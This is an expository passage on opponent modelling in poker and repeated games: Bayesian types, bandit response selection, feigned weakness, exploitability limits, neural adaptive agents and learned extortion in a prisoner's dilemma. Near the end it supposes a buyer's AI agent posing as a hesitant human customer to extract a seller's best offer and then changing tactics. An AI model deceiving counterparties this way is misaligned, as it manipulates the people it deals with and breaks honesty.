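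Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, applied the method to poker. When a hand ends with a fold, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so their program added up the probabilities for every hand the opponent might have held. Its list of types was a random sample of 1,000 policies. They compared three ways to respond:

- Play the best response to the combined prediction.
- Play the best response to the most probable type.
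- Pick a type at random according to the current probabilities, and play the best response to it.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the first two methods play paper when the belief is 80%. The third plays rock a fifth of the time, which earns less for now but tests the opponent in more ways.

All three did well in 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em when the opponents came from the same distribution as the sample. Against an exact equilibrium player, a single opponent type dominated the belief within 20 hands, although the distribution was a poor match for equilibrium play. So a program can quickly assign a high probability to a wrong model. Southey and colleagues note that a larger sample would reduce this problem. They also assumed that the opponent's policy never changed, which they call unrealistic.

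### Choosing among prepared responses

A program can also learn which response works without identifying its opponent. Johanson and colleagues tried this in limit hold'em in 2007. They prepared responses to four programs (PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298) and used the UCB1 algorithm to choose among the responses during a match.

UCB1 is a *bandit algorithm*, named after the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. In its standard form, it picks the option with the highest value of

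average winnings so far + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

where winnings are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, n is the total number of tries and nⱼ is the number of tries of option j. The second term favours options that the algorithm has rarely tried.

One version of the program chose among ordinary best responses, and another chose among restricted Nash responses, which limit the loss if the model is wrong. Each played 1,000-hand matches against the four programs and two more, Bluffbot and Monash, which other developers had built independently.

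Against the four familiar programs, both versions won more on average than the near-equilibrium player CFR5. But the best-response version did better than CFR5 only against A80 and worse against the other three, and it did poorly against the two unfamiliar programs. The restricted version won less from A80 than the best-response version did, but it lost to none of the programs and had a higher average than CFR5 against both groups. Adaptation didn't make up for brittle responses, because the program still had to play them while it was learning.

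Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* that UCB1's guarantees assume nobody manipulates the payouts, which is reasonable for slot machines but not for poker opponents. They switched to a modified version of Exp4, an algorithm designed for payouts that an adversary may control. It plays a weighted blend of all the responses and updates its estimate for every response after each hand, including those with little weight.

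They built responses to 13 programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and picked four that together covered the field well. The table shows average winnings against programs that imitated the 2010 competitors, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Against the 4 selected competitors | Against all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium player | 369 | 174 |
| UCB with 4 responses | 680 | 275 |
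| Exp4 with 4 responses | 733 | 293 |
| Exp4 with 13 responses | 660 | 290 |

The program with 13 responses had every response that the smaller one had, yet it won less from the four selected competitors because it spent more hands finding out which response to use. A program designed for every conceivable kind of machine would also need more hands to choose its response.

Bard and colleagues then tested the program with four responses against the 2011 competitors, which it hadn't been specifically prepared for. It won an average of 317, compared with 277 for the next best program, and would have won the event that rewards exploiting weak opponents. The group's actual 2011 entry had come third with 224. Poker programs evidently shared general weaknesses from one year to the next. The experiment included no people, so it doesn't show whether responses prepared for people would work against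 machines.

### Feigned weakness

An adaptive program loses hands while it learns, and its opponent can also teach it something false. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare such an opponent to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, credit Sandholm with an earlier account of this "get-taught-and-exploited problem".

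A deceiver has to play badly for a while. In the two-type example, suppose the program plays paper whenever the human type is at least as likely as the machine type. An opponent who plays ten rocks in a row loses ten rounds and raises the odds that they are human to 1,024:1. If they then play only scissors, they win ten rounds before the odds are even again. At constant stakes, these wins only make up for the losses, but the opponent comes out ahead if the stakes rise after the first ten rounds, as they do for the pool shark.

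Ahmadi and colleagues show that deception can increase a player's winnings even when the stakes stay constant. One of their examples resembles matching pennies, except that the player who wants to match can also sit out for a tiny payoff. This player is a simple learner that always picks whatever would have earned the most against the other player's past moves. The deceiver alternates between tails and heads. Whenever heads and tails have come up equally often, the learner sits out. After an extra tails, the learner bets on tails, and the deceiver wins by showing heads. The deceiver thus wins a penny every second round, while no fixed mixture of heads and tails, announced in advance, could win anything on average.

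They also prove that finding the best deception against this kind of learner, or even approximating it, is computationally hard in general, including in zero-sum games. This gives an adaptive program little protection, because a deceiver can profit without finding the best deception.

Learning algorithms that randomise can also be exploited. Guo and Mu studied Hedge, an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have done well. They found that in zero-sum games where each player has two possible moves, the best play against Hedge is a repeating cycle, except for a short stretch at the end. Their result assumes that the opponent knows the program uses Hedge.

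### Taking more risk as evidence grows

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe a method that deals with both problems by limiting how much the program can lose at each stage. The program starts with an equilibrium policy and then does the following:

1. It groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group.
2. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when the whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals are wide enough that, under the method's assumptions, the chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%.
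3. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest deviation that fits the data.
4. At a few set points in the match, it computes restricted responses to this model. As long as they pass the next check, it can raise p, the weight it puts on the model, by up to two steps at a time.
5. Before using a new policy, it calculates the policy's exact exploitability and rejects the policy if this exceeds a fixed limit.

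The last step doesn't depend on the opponent model. If the model is wrong, the program may miss a chance to win more, but its average loss stays within the limit even against an opponent who knows its policy.

The main test used Leduc hold'em with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. The opponents were 24 scripted programs, half of which made one or two glaring mistakes, while the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of an 800-hand match:

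| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any policy used |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the cautious model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled response | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.14 |
| Full best response, but only after a test confirms that it wins money | 0.034 | Not checked |

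The schedule added little, since a fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well. However, a fixed p doesn't guarantee that exploitability stays within the limit. In a smaller comparison, a p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248, well above it.

Li and Huang also tested an opponent that feigned a weakness and then switched to the best response once the program began exploiting it. Their program lost 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the limit lost 1.25.

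The method is still slow to find small weaknesses. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs on the order of 1,000 observations to confirm it, but an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations per group. Of the 12 opponents with scattered small errors, the program moved away from equilibrium against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000, though a person would rarely play that long.

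Leduc is also small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability in a few milliseconds, which isn't possible in no-limit hold'em.

### Learning to exploit from past hands

A designer can also train a neural network to adapt, without specifying opponent types or statistical tests. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) adds a memory of past hands to the design of AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program. One part of the network condenses each finished hand into a summary, and another combines the summaries into a description of the opponent. The program uses this description alongside its cards and the betting in the current hand.

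It trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider collection of its past versions, and hand-made weak players that caricature human styles. In Leduc, for example, the "maniac" raises 95% of the time, and the "calling station" calls every bet.

To measure what the memory contributed, Murgoci and colleagues tested the same trained program with its history hidden. These are its average winnings in big blinds per hand, in Leduc and in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards:

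| Game and opponents | With history | History hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 8 weak players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, 12 new players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, 7 weak players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, 7 new players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, about half of the winnings depended on the history, and the program did as well against new opponents as against familiar ones. But many of the new opponents were variations on the old ones, such as a softer maniac that raises 75% of the time. The low figures for new opponents in Kuhn poker are less surprising because one of those opponents plays an equilibrium strategy.

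Against an equilibrium player in Leduc, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even. This suggests that it can hold back when it finds nothing to exploit, but doesn't show that it is safe from exploitation, because an equilibrium player makes no attempt to exploit its opponent. In the study, AlphaExploitem did not face an attacker trained against it or opponents that feign weakness. Almost all its test opponents followed fixed policies, and none were people.

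*StratFormer* (2026) separates recognition from exploitation during training. The program first learns to predict its opponents while mostly playing an equilibrium strategy, with some random moves to test their responses. It starts learning to exploit them only once its predictions are good enough. In both stages, a tenth of the training data comes from games against an equilibrium player, which should make the program less likely to detect weaknesses that aren't there.

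### Rivals trained in a mixed pool

Poker programs adapt to win more from their opponents. In games where both sides can gain, adaptation can also lead to cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, in which agents built at Google played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma.

The agents played half of their training games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed policies. They were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained without the fixed opponents ended up defecting, as did agents trained against the mixed pool but told each opponent's identity at the start.

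Weis and colleagues explain the result with a series of experiments. An agent trained only against fixed policies learned to work out its opponent's policy during a game and respond to it. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, which meant steering the adaptive agent into cooperating while taking a larger share of the points. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With a second training algorithm, however, this last step was unstable, and some pairs went back to defecting.

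An agent that knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the other agent can't influence it by rewarding cooperation. In this experiment, reliable labels made both players worse off. Adaptation again created a weakness, since it left the frozen agent open to extortion.

The agents were small recurrent networks, although VentureBeat described them as language models. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could apply the same idea to language-model agents by varying the prompts, training and policies of their opponents. The proposal is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

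### When people and machines are hard to tell apart

None of these experiments required a program to tell people from machines, and that may not be the most useful distinction. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found that in rock-paper-scissors, GPT OSS seems to predict its opponents much as people do, while GPT 5.1 does not. A program that classed both as machines could choose the wrong response to one of them. It would do better to track which of an opponent's habits affect its winnings, as a bandit algorithm does indirectly.

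People who take advice from AI are especially difficult to classify. For example, a chess player might choose most moves alone but ask an engine for help in complicated positions. After 30 ordinary moves, a program might classify the player as an unaided person with near certainty and set a trap that most people would miss, but the player is likely to consult the engine at just that point.

One partial remedy is to allow for a change of type during the game. If the program assumes a 5% chance before each move that an unaided player will turn to an engine, the probability it assigns to the next move being the person's own can never exceed 95%. It will then avoid traps that lose too much when they fail, but it will also win less from people who never use an engine.

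Mistaking a machine for a person does little harm as long as the machine keeps imitating people, because a policy tuned to people should work on it roughly as well as on the people it copies. A machine that stops imitating people once the stakes are high enough is more dangerous. A buyer's agent, for instance, could write like a hesitant customer to draw out a seller's best offer, then bargain in a very different way. The seller might not be able to predict the change from the agent's earlier messages.

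In a two-player zero-sum game, an exploitability limit would still protect the program from such a switch, but a negotiating agent has no equivalent protection.
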